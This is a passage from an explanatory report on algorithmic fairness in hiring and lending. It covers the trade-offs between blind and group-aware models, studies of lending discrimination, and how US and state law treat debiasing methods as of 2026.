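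Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved a similar result for models that predict an amount, such as a salary. The best blind model under demographic parity relies on an estimate of the hidden attribute, and in general it does not preserve the order of merit within a group. They also found that the best blind classifier under demographic parity can refuse an applicant when a lender approves many people, yet approve the same applicant when the lender approves fewer.

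### Hair length and hiring

Lipton and colleagues use a simulated employer to illustrate the problem. Past managers hired on work experience alone, and an applicant with about ten years' experience had an even chance of getting a job. Men average 11 years of experience and women 5, so the managers hired far more men. The records also contain hair length, which had no effect on past hiring. On a scale from 0 to 35, it averages about 17.5 for women and 7.8 for men.

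A blind model can equalise hiring rates only by using something that differs between men and women in the opposite direction from experience. Hair length is the only such input. To see roughly how this works, consider the score

experience + 0.6 × hair length

The model's average score is 15.5 for women and 15.7 for men, so an employer using a cut-off of 16 for everyone would hire similar shares of both. A woman with 13 years of experience and hair of length 4 scores 15.4 and is rejected, though the old managers would probably have hired her. A man with 8 years of experience and hair of length 15 scores 17 and is hired, though they would probably have rejected him.

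The researchers simulated 2,000 applicants, trained a disparate learning process on 70% of them and tested it on the rest. The process, a method from Zafar and colleagues, limits the correlation between predictions and the protected attribute. The model hired women at 105% of the rate for men, but it rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short and hired some less experienced men because theirs was long.

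The employer could reach parity by setting a separate cut-off for each sex and hiring the most experienced women and the most experienced men. To hire half of each group, it would set the cut-offs near 5 years for women and 11 for men. A man with 9 years of experience would then lose out to a woman with 6, solely because of his sex. Those who favour blindness object to this. However, the blind model also ranks a less experienced person above a more experienced one, based on their hair.

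### The admissions test and five public datasets

No real employer is likely to use hair length, so Lipton and colleagues also tested the method on about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large American university. The data covered 11 years and included test scores, country of origin, fields of interest and the faculty reviewers' verdict on whether each applicant was good enough. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias for the method to correct by changing the verdict to a rejection for 25% of the women whom the reviewers had accepted.

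They trained the models on half of the applicants and tested them on the rest. The other inputs revealed little about gender, and a model that used them to predict it had an AUC of only 0.59. Even so, the disparate learning process tended to reject applicants whose inputs were more typical of men and admit those whose inputs were more typical of women. It rejected 43 applicants whom the ordinary model would have admitted, including five women, even though the method was meant to help women.

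Five women out of roughly 4,500 test applicants is a small number, and the discrimination was artificial. The method's limited ability to achieve parity is more striking. The ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men, and the disparate learning process could raise that ratio only to 77.6%. Group-specific thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and could reach about 100% if the university accepted a further loss of less than one percentage point in accuracy.

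The researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets that already contained differences between groups. The table gives the selection-rate ratio, with accuracy in brackets. The last column shows the ratio that group-specific thresholds reached at the same accuracy as the disparate learning process.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Ordinary model | Disparate learning process | Group-specific thresholds |
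|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 31% (0.85) | 29% (0.85) | 53% |
| Marketing | Marital status | 82% (0.89) | 102% (0.89) | 100% |
| Credit | Sex | 88% (0.82) | 85% (0.74) | 100% |
| Employee attrition | Marital status | 65% (0.87) | 69% (0.86) | 100% |
| Customer attrition | Marital status | 49% (0.80) | 84% (0.79) | 100% |

The thresholds did much better on four of the five, but blindness does not explain the whole difference. On the credit data, the disparate learning process worsened accuracy and the ratio, which Lipton and colleagues attribute to the approximations in this method. A better blind method would narrow the difference, but by the theorem it could not beat thresholds set with perfect knowledge of the probabilities.

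Lipton and colleagues give two other reasons to prefer thresholds. A policymaker can understand what it means to admit women above one score and men above another, whereas the settings of a disparate learning process are hard to interpret. Thresholds also leave the scores unchanged. After a disparate learning process, a score of 70% may no longer estimate an applicant's chance of repaying, which is a serious drawback for a lender that uses the score to set an interest rate.

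### What happens when lenders may not use gender

The theorem is about the price of reaching parity. A lender that only wants accurate scores can also lose by leaving out group membership. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* describes a case in which women are better borrowers than men with the same work experience, but make up a minority of past borrowers. To put numbers on it, suppose 72% of women with three years' experience repay, compared with 50% of men, and the lender requires 60%. If men are 80% of past borrowers with that experience, a blind model estimates everyone's chance at

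0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 72% = 54.4%

and refuses everyone. An aware model would approve the women, whom the blind model judges mostly by the record of the men.

*Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect. Kelley recalls in Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley* that the idea came from people in the industry, who said their lending models followed the rules but still seemed to disadvantage women. The study used records of more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international lender, to simulate what the same company could do under three legal regimes.

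| Regime | Example | What the lender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gender collected and used | Singapore | Give the model gender as an input, or take any of the steps below |
| Gender collected but barred from the model | European Union | Rebalance the training data, or use gender to choose the model's settings |
| Gender neither collected nor used | United States, for non-mortgage loans | Guess gender with a model trained in another country |

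Excluding gender increased discrimination by nearly 2.8 times and reduced profit by about 0.25%. Discrimination here means the difference between men and women in PPV, the share of approved applicants who repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender may be holding women to a stricter standard. The measure is imperfect because PPV can differ between groups even when the scores are calibrated, and the 2.8 multiple doesn't show the gap's absolute size. In one simulation reported in Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, allowing gender in the model would have reduced women's rejection rate by 30% to 50% while leaving men's unchanged.

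The loss of a useful input can explain the effect in traditional statistical models such as logistic regression. In machine-learning models, according to Kelley and colleagues, removing gender also changed how the training procedure built and selected other inputs. For instance, an input that is informative only in combination with gender may drop out along with it. Machine-learning models were nevertheless less discriminatory and more profitable than the traditional ones.

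In the middle regime, the lender can add copies of women's records to the training data or remove some of the men's. If the borrowers with three years' experience become half women and half men, the blind estimate in the example above rises to 61%, and the lender approves everyone. Women get the loans they deserve, but men with a 50% chance of repaying get loans too, which reduces profit. The lender can also use gender to choose the model's hyperparameters (the settings a developer fixes before training) and then fit the model without gender. All these steps reduced discrimination in the simulations, with different effects on profit and predictive quality.

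Where the law forbids even collecting gender, a lender that works only in that country has no gender data for debiasing its model. A multinational lender can train a second model in a country that allows collection and use it to predict the gender of applicants elsewhere. These predictions were up to 91% accurate. Using them in place of actual gender cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%.

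This is a deliberate version of the g(X) described by Lipton and colleagues. The lending model never receives anyone's gender, so the system passes the literal blindness test, but it treats people according to the gender it infers. Its mistakes affect people who are unusual for their gender. A creditworthy woman whose records look like a man's loses her loan, much like the short-haired applicant in the hiring example.

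### Who gains and who loses from an aware model

In these simulations, women gain from an aware model. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues found that race can work in the opposite direction when they audited a large American online lending platform (*Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, 2025, revised 2026). The platform approves and prices personal loans automatically, without using race or gender. The researchers had records of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, including repayments and all the inputs to the platform's risk model.

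They used a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable, because riskier borrowers pay higher interest. If loans to one group earn more, the lender has probably charged that group too much for its risk. Comparing default rates would be less informative, because a lender that estimates risk accurately and approves everyone below a 10% risk of default will still see a higher default rate in a group with a larger share of borrowers close to 10%.

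The table shows the yearly return on the loans and the share of borrowers who defaulted. The last two columns show the changes, in percentage points, that Coots and colleagues predict if the lender switched to an aware model.

| Group | Return | Default rate | Change in approval rate | Change in interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 7.7% | 13.4% | −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% | 10.6% to 12.4% | about +1 | almost none |
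| Women | 9.1% | 10.5% | +1.5 | almost none |
| Men | 8.3% | 11.8% | −0.5 | +0.3 |

Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men got cheap loans, and women got expensive ones. Women and men paid nearly the same average interest rate, 19.6% and 19.7%, although women defaulted less often.

Coots and colleagues considered two other explanations for the gaps. The lender deliberately seeks higher returns on riskier loans, but its target returns for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so this policy should have produced the opposite pattern. Black borrowers and men might also have been better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. But the gaps remained when the researchers used 125,345 later applications to estimate returns if every approved applicant had taken the first loan they asked for.

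The most likely cause is miscalibration. The lender did not share its risk score, so the researchers trained their own blind model on the same inputs. It underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. Among people who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, so the lender's own model probably makes the same errors. Similar studies have found that credit scores underestimate the risk for Black borrowers and that criminal risk tools overestimate the risk that women will reoffend.

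A model that could see race and gender corrected the errors for every group. Its overall performance was almost the same as the blind model's, with an AUC of 0.667 rather than 0.665. Race and gender changed the approval rate for Black borrowers by three percentage points, but a developer who compared only the AUCs would conclude that they add nothing.

Race can still predict default after a model accounts for income and credit history. Coots and colleagues suggest that the permitted inputs may miss something relevant, such as whether a borrower has relatives who can lend them money in an emergency. If so, better inputs could correct the model without using race. But nobody knows which inputs would be enough, or whether lenders could collect them.

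Blindness therefore makes loans more expensive for women relative to their risk and cheaper for Black borrowers, although the same law protects both groups. For a Black woman, correcting for gender would lower the interest rate and correcting for race would raise it. In the survey by Nyarko and colleagues, many people gave up their preference for race-blind tools when they read that such a tool overestimates the risk posed by Black defendants. On this lending platform, using race to make the model more accurate would raise Black borrowers' interest rates.

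The findings also show that the effect of using group membership depends on how a lender uses it. A lender can set group-specific thresholds for demographic parity to raise the approval rate of the group with the lower rate. It can also use an aware risk model to make each group's scores accurate, which can widen the gap in approvals. A lender could do both by estimating risk with an aware model and then lowering the cut-off for the disadvantaged group, as in the theorem. A law that permitted lenders to use race without restricting how they used it would allow either policy.

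These figures come from one lender, and the size and direction of the gaps may differ at other lenders. American lenders generally can't collect data on race or gender for non-mortgage loans, so the platform inferred race from names and addresses, and gender from first names. It had no estimate of race for about 15% of borrowers and no estimate of gender for 17%. Other research suggests that inferred data can make racial disparities look smaller than they are. The profit test also leaves out people who never got a loan, so a lender that refused Black applicants at random but charged the rest fairly would pass it. Coots and colleagues present the predicted changes under an aware model only as an illustration, and note that current lending law would forbid such a model.

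### Should lenders be allowed to use the attribute?

Kelley and colleagues want lawmakers to reconsider the restrictions. They say lenders should at least be able to collect protected attributes to measure discrimination, and ideally to reduce it, in return for greater accountability. Coots and colleagues note that when Congress passed the lending laws about fifty years ago, loan officers used their own discretion, and forbidding them to consider race or sex was a natural safeguard. An automated model has no such discretion, and the same rule can make its prices less accurate.

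But the ban has a practical defence. In MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019), the law professor Andrew Selbst warns that allowing race and gender as inputs would let bad actors discriminate in ways that are hard to police. An investigator who finds race among a model's inputs has found a violation under the ban, but would otherwise have to work out whether the lender was using it to correct an error or to exploit a group. Selbst also worries that a model with two gender categories could harm nonbinary and trans people by misjudging them.

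There is also an objection of principle to letting the model see group membership. A calibrated score is right about groups on average, but that doesn't help a Black borrower who would certainly have repaid and would probably pay more under the aware model because of other people's defaults. Blind models also judge people by the records of others, but they do so on the basis of income or past debts, which borrowers have at least some power to change. But a creditworthy woman who pays too much under a blind model has the same kind of complaint, since she is paying for men's defaults.

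Collecting the attribute only for testing avoids most of Selbst's concern, because the model that makes decisions still doesn't receive it. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of a hiring model that Amazon trained on the records of its mostly male workforce. Amazon had removed names and gender from the training data, but the model still favoured men. The company discovered this before using the model on real applicants, because it had kept the gender data and could compare results by gender.

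## Which debiasing methods does United States law permit?

American law lets a company keep gender data to check its model's results, as Amazon did, but usually forbids giving that data to a model that scores applicants. Many debiasing methods fall between these two uses because they use group membership to build the model but leave it out of the inputs. Judges have ruled on exams and admissions policies that resemble these methods, but lawyers disagree about how far those rulings extend. The federal government has also begun to abandon the rules that gave companies a legal reason to reduce disparities.

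### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Three statutes cover most private uses of classifiers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 governs employment, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 governs housing and home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) governs all lending. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds public bodies, such as courts that use risk scores.

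Federal antidiscrimination statutes forbid disparate treatment, and an accurate statistic is rarely a defence. The Los Angeles water department once made female employees pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund, because women live longer on average and so collect more. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted the statistic but held that the department had violated Title VII, because the statute protects individuals and many women die earlier than the average man. An employer therefore can't justify a model that uses a protected trait such as sex by showing that it is better calibrated than one that doesn't.

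The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel sets out in its June 2026 opinion. Suppose an employer's classifier selects 560 of 1,000 applicants from group A for interview and 370 of 1,000 from group B.

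1. A rejected applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The selection-rate ratio of 0.66 helps, but the applicant must also tie it to the classifier rather than to, say, a recruiter's later choices.
2. The employer must then show that the classifier is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example with evidence that high scorers do the job better.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

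The first step is difficult when a model combines hundreds of inputs, because it may be impossible to tell which input is responsible. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated, Title VII allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice.

An employer also can't excuse a disparity at one stage by compensating for it at the next. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of the black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, but the Supreme Court held that the final figures did not excuse the exam's disparity. A company worried that its classifier creates a disparity therefore has to fix the classifier, rather than rely on recruiters to even out the shortlist.

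### Adjusting scores by group

In the 1980s, public employment offices ranked many people who took the government's general aptitude test only against others of the same racial or ethnic group. Black and white applicants at the 70th percentile of their own groups got the same score, even if their raw results differed. Critics called this race norming, and Congress banned it in 1991. Section 703(l) of Title VII forbids employers to "adjust the scores of, use different cutoffs for, or otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

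Several debiasing methods do what the statute prohibits. Group-specific thresholds and reject-option classification both, in effect, apply different cut-offs to different groups. Equalised-odds post-processing alters results when it randomly turns some of one group's approvals into refusals. The disparate impact remover applies race norming to each input instead of to the final score. An employer might argue that a classifier that reads CVs is not a "test", a word the statute leaves undefined. Even if that argument succeeded, giving two people with the same score different answers because of race or sex would still be ordinary disparate treatment.

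Similarly, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, says that a creditor may not take a protected attribute "into account in any system of evaluating the creditworthiness of applicants". This rules out separate cut-offs and the aware models that Kelley et al. and Coots et al. simulated. Age is a partial exception because a statistically sound scoring system may use it, as long as being 62 or over does not count against an applicant.

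The one open way for lenders to favour a disadvantaged group was to set up a special purpose credit program, a separate lending scheme with its own written plan. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, largely removed this option. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. To use another protected attribute, they need evidence that each borrower would not have got credit without the program.

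The law on age and disability in employment is more permissive. In *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act does not stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. The Americans with Disabilities Act likewise gives no claim to someone treated worse for not having a disability, and section 703(l) covers neither age nor disability. Federal law therefore seems to allow an employer to set a lower cut-off for applicants over 50, although state law may not.

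Criminal justice provides another exception, at least for sex. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his COMPAS scores, and Loomis objected that the tool used gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the objection in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that omitted gender would be less accurate for both, and the court held that using gender to improve accuracy served no discriminatory purpose.

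This is close to the argument that failed in *Manhart*. The outcomes differed partly because Title VII does not govern sentencing, and partly because Loomis made a due process claim but no equal protection claim. The court also found that he had not shown that the judge relied on gender. The decision therefore gives modest support, in one state, for using sex as an input to public risk scores. It does not help a public body that wants to use race, because that use must survive strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply a less demanding test to sex.

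### Changing a test before and after people take it

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for promotion in its fire department. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of both black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. Given the vacancies, the city could not have promoted any black candidates to captain or lieutenant. It threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

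In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, holding that discarding the results because of the race of those who had done well was disparate treatment. The city could justify it only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have lost a disparate impact case. The low pass rates supported only the first of the three steps in such a case, since the exams were job-related and the city had no good evidence of an equally valid alternative. The Court added that because section 703(l) bars employers from rescoring a test by race, they may not take the larger step of discarding it for the same reason.

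But the opinion allows an employer, before giving a test, to consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer that compares several classifiers on past records before putting one into use is doing this. One that withdraws a classifier after applicants have received their scores, and rescores them with another, looks much more like New Haven. Replacing a classifier that is in continuous use probably counts as design, because a new model introduced in March changes nothing for people scored in February. Future applicants also have no stake in the old model comparable to the firefighters' stake in an exam they had spent months studying for.

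*Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), from the federal appeals court that covers New York, more closely resembles debiasing. After more than 25,000 people took a police entrance exam with 25 sections, the designers used the results to find a combination of nine sections that validly tested for the job and disadvantaged minority candidates less. The county counted only those nine. The court upheld this under both section 703(l) and the Constitution, because the county scored everyone on the same sections. It reasoned that wanting to reduce the harm that earlier exams had done to minority candidates is different from intending to discriminate against everyone else.

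The designers in *Hayden* used group data to build the scoring rule, but no candidate's score depended on that candidate's group. The same is true of a disparate learning process. The precedent is not secure, however, because it predates *Ricci* and because the county chose which sections to count after candidates had taken the exam, which a court might now see as altering the results.

### Group data used only in training

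Pauline Kim, a law professor, defends many uses of race in building models in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She argues that one should first ask whether a particular step discriminates at all, whereas other scholars had assumed that any such use discriminates against white people and had asked whether affirmative action law could excuse it. Building a model involves many choices, such as what to predict, which records to learn from and how to weigh different errors. A developer who considers race when making these choices does not necessarily treat any applicant worse because of race. If a model underrates black applicants because it learned from biased evaluations, correcting it removes an advantage that white applicants had no right to.

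Deborah Hellman goes further in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that the law permits some uses of racial classifications within an algorithm and that a model may sometimes use race to determine which other facts are informative about a person. Her argument could cover a model that takes race as an input when making decisions, as well as one that uses it only in training. Section 703(l) would still be an obstacle to such a model in hiring, as would Regulation B in lending, so the argument is more promising for public risk scores, where no equivalent statute applies.

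In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang predict that judges will treat many fairness techniques as affirmative action, which would put public bodies at serious risk under the equal protection guarantee. They look for a narrower justification in government-contracting cases, which have allowed race-based remedies tied to an organisation's own past discrimination. Lipton and colleagues raise a similar doubt on mathematical grounds, because a model that doesn't use a protected attribute can make the same decisions as one that does if it has good enough proxies.

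The Supreme Court strengthened the sceptics' position in 2023 when it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The decision does not settle whether developers may use race in training, because the universities considered each applicant's race when making admissions decisions, which a blind model cannot do. But the Court also warned universities not to do indirectly what it had forbidden them to do directly.

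The Office of Legal Counsel takes the strictest view. In its opinion, even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination against members of the group whose share falls if its purpose is to alter racial balance. The opinion doesn't mention algorithms, but its description would also cover reweighing training records to bring approval rates closer together, as well as the choice of exam sections in *Hayden*.

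The case law gives this view mixed support. The opinion relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting rights case in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny because race had played a role in a government decision. It also cites a dissent by Justice Samuel Alito from 2024, when the Court declined to hear a challenge to the admissions policy of Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia. The school had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best students from each middle school. Asian American applicants' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court had upheld the policy, which applied the same criteria to everyone without reference to race, and that ruling stands.

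Reweighing differs from a neutral admissions policy in that it classifies individuals by group. In the lending example, borrowers in A who repaid get less weight than borrowers in B who repaid, solely because of their group. A defender can reply that these are past borrowers, who gain and lose nothing, and that every new applicant faces the same formula. That reply seems right for most models, but it is weak when the inputs include a near-perfect proxy for group, such as the language an applicant speaks at home.

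Whether the law permits a correction may depend more on its purpose than on the algorithm. The bank whose officers favoured A, although both groups were equally likely to repay, could reweigh its records to remove the officers' bias and defend this as a way to predict repayment better, without mentioning racial balance. The example lender is in a weaker position, because its repayment records are accurate and the groups' base rates differ. If it reweighs those records, it gives up some accuracy to narrow the gap, and it would find it hard to claim another purpose.

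The table shows where the methods stand for race and sex in hiring and lending.

| Method | Legal position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a model's results by group | Generally accepted | Nobody's result depends on group |
| Changing the inputs or the prediction target for everyone before use | Generally accepted | *Ricci* allows fair design in advance, though the Office of Legal Counsel objects if the purpose is racial balance |
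| Reweighing or relabelling, with a blind model | Disputed | Group affects the training records but not an applicant's inputs |
| Reductions or adversarial debiasing, with a blind model | Disputed | Same |
| Reductions or adversarial debiasing, with an aware model | Barred | The model uses the applicant's group to decide |
| Disparate impact remover | Barred | It ranks people within their own group |
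| Group-specific thresholds, equalised-odds post-processing, reject option | Barred | They use different cut-offs or alter results by group |

### The end of disparate impact in federal credit rules

For about fifty years, Regulation B recognised an "effects test" borrowed from *Griggs*, so a lender could break the law by using a neutral model that had an unjustified unequal effect. The CFPB's rule of 22 April 2026 removed the test from 21 July, and the regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for it. As Greenberg Traurig explains, the CFPB reasoned that the statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes, and that this phrase refers to reasons rather than effects. The CFPB added that liability for effects could push lenders to balance their decisions by race.

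The rule also covers proxies, which may matter more for debiasing. Under a new official comment, neutral criteria remain unlawful when they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on protected characteristics. This most obviously covers a lender that uses postcodes to avoid black neighbourhoods, but the word "advantaging" applies equally to a lender that trains a blind model to favour applicants who resemble members of B. The best blind model reaches demographic parity in this way, according to Hou and Zhang's formula. A disparate learning process that aims at parity is therefore riskier for lenders than it was before July, even though the rule does not mention such processes.

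Opponents have challenged the rule in two courts. In the first suit, filed in Washington, D.C., on 27 May, the plaintiffs argue that the rule is arbitrary, exceeds the CFPB's powers and is invalid because of how the agency's acting director was appointed (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026). They include two non-profit groups and two businesses: BLDS, which does statistical analysis for lenders, and the software developer SolasAI (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

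Borrowers can also sue lenders directly and argue that ECOA still covers unequal effects. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide what a statute means without having to defer to an agency. A lender that followed the CFPB's rule in good faith would have some protection under ECOA, even if a court later struck the rule down. It is debatable whether this protection covers a failure to look for disparities.

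Home loans are different because the Fair Housing Act also applies. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this statute covers disparate impact. The CFPB has no power to change that. Under the ruling, a claimant must show that the lender's policy caused a statistical gap, not just that the gap exists.

### Title VII after the June 2026 opinion

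Employment law has changed less than lending law because disparate impact is in the text of Title VII, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts this but reads the statute so narrowly that it would prohibit only practices that suggest intentional discrimination.

On its reading, an employer satisfies the second step by showing that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed to be job-related. The applicant must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and, at the third step, that an alternative would work equally well, taking cost into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the applicant loses. An employer whose classifier predicts performance even moderately well would almost never lose under these rules.

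Lawyers disagree about whom the opinion binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says that it binds every federal agency, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says that it binds only the EEOC, which requested it. Under either reading, it does not bind courts. Whichever is right, agencies are moving away from disparate impact. On 30 June, the EEOC withdrew two documents that were nearly forty years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing disparate impact cases.

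Employers who follow the opinion are taking a risk. Title VII protects employers who rely in good faith on a written interpretation by the EEOC, but this opinion came from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder to decide whether to keep testing hiring tools for unequal effects. An employer that stops testing may have no defence ready when a rejected applicant sues. If an employer tests a model and then changes it, a different applicant could use the records as evidence of a racial motive. Since *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), members of a majority group can bring such a claim without meeting any extra requirement.

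The most important pending case about hiring software avoids some of this dispute. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 employers that used its products had rejected him. In 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action over age discrimination. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss the claims then before her (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

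More than 15,000 people have joined the collective against Workday. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break it up, and opposed separate classes for race, sex, age and disability that it says could include millions of people. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, and that two different companies built the three disputed features, which each customer switches on and configures. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

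Workday disputes the first step, where applicants must connect a disparity to a particular practice. If 11,500 organisations use the software with different settings, there may be thousands of practices rather than one. The judge has not yet decided whether any of the features had an unlawful effect. The June opinion expressly excludes age, so it does not apply to the age claims. But disparate impact protection is weaker for age than for race or sex. An employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and under *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) the employer need not consider whether a less harmful alternative exists.

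### What the states require

Several states still impose the duty that federal agencies are giving up. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Greenberg Traurig lists Illinois as another state where such claims are possible. Since January 2026, Illinois has also forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected attribute. Under California rules in force since October 2025, an employer's testing for bias, or failure to test, is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections.

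The conflict between state and federal law is clearest in the lawsuit over New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, adopted in December 2025. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the association's complaint, filed in September 2026. The association says the rule lets a claimant rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without showing that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. In housing and home lending, the lender must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The association argues that the surest way to avoid liability is to take race into account, which federal law forbids.

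The bankers' argument is strong for group-specific thresholds, which would satisfy an outcome duty but break ECOA. It is less convincing if lenders can reduce disparities without ever using an applicant's race, for example by dropping an input that adds little to accuracy or collecting better data on applicants with short credit histories. Whether the two duties conflict therefore depends largely on whether the disputed methods in the table are legal. The bankers are nearly right if courts adopt the Office of Legal Counsel's view that a neutral change made to alter racial balance is discrimination, but lenders have a lawful way to comply if courts follow Kim. No judge had ruled on the complaint when Romero reported it.

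Colorado has moved away from outcome requirements. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful unequal effects. The Act was unusually permissive toward debiasing because its definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of a system solely to test for and reduce discrimination, or to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity. The legislature postponed the duty of care and then replaced it with requirements for notice, a way to correct wrong information and human review, which take effect in January 2027.

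These are procedural protections in the wider sense that Xiang and Raji defend, and are compatible with any debiasing method or none. The example lender could meet them while approving 56% of A and 37% of B. Under this law, a borrower in B could correct a wrong income figure but could not object that the model refuses too many good borrowers in B. Existing discrimination law would still apply to that complaint.

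Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish an annual audit of their automated hiring tools, including selection-rate ratios, but it does not require any particular ratio. According to Mills, the maximum penalty is $1,500 a day per violation. Connecticut leaves the choice of debiasing method to employers and, since October 2026, has barred them from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

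### Choosing a method without an outcome duty

Before 2026, a lender with a selection-rate ratio of 0.66 risked a disparate impact claim if it did nothing and a disparate treatment claim if it corrected the gap too directly. A disparate learning process was an attractive compromise. The disparate impact risk has now mostly gone for a lender that makes only car or personal loans, and only in states without their own disparate impact rules. For such a lender, the legally safest model is a blind one trained to predict repayment with no fairness constraint.

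The change also weakens the defence of lenders that continue debiasing. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court accepted that an employer could take race into account if it had strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. If ECOA contains no such liability, a lender cannot make that argument. Employers still can, because Title VII is unchanged, but on the narrow reading in the June opinion they could rarely show that they would otherwise have been liable.

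Methods that improve accuracy are much less affected, since a lender can justify them without mentioning group. The bank that trained its model on its officers' biased decisions could instead train it to predict repayment, wherever it has the records. This would remove much of the bias without weighting anyone by group. Correcting unreliable labels and gathering more data on a group that the model predicts badly have the same advantage, but none of these methods guarantees a particular ratio.

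Lenders have no more freedom to use protected attributes now that the outcome duty has ended. The aware models that would have corrected the errors found by Kelley et al. and Coots et al. remain illegal. A woman who pays too much because a blind model estimates her risk partly from men's defaults cannot ask the lender to consider her sex. Until July 2026 she could at least have argued under Regulation B that the model had an unjustified effect on women.

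National lenders and mortgage lenders have less freedom to change their practices. A lender that uses one model across the country has to comply with New York law and the Fair Housing Act as well as the CFPB's rules, unless it builds separate models for different states and products. Applicants also have five years to sue under ECOA, so someone the model refuses today could sue as late as 2031, when the rules may be different.

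## Can a search among equally good models meet both requirements?

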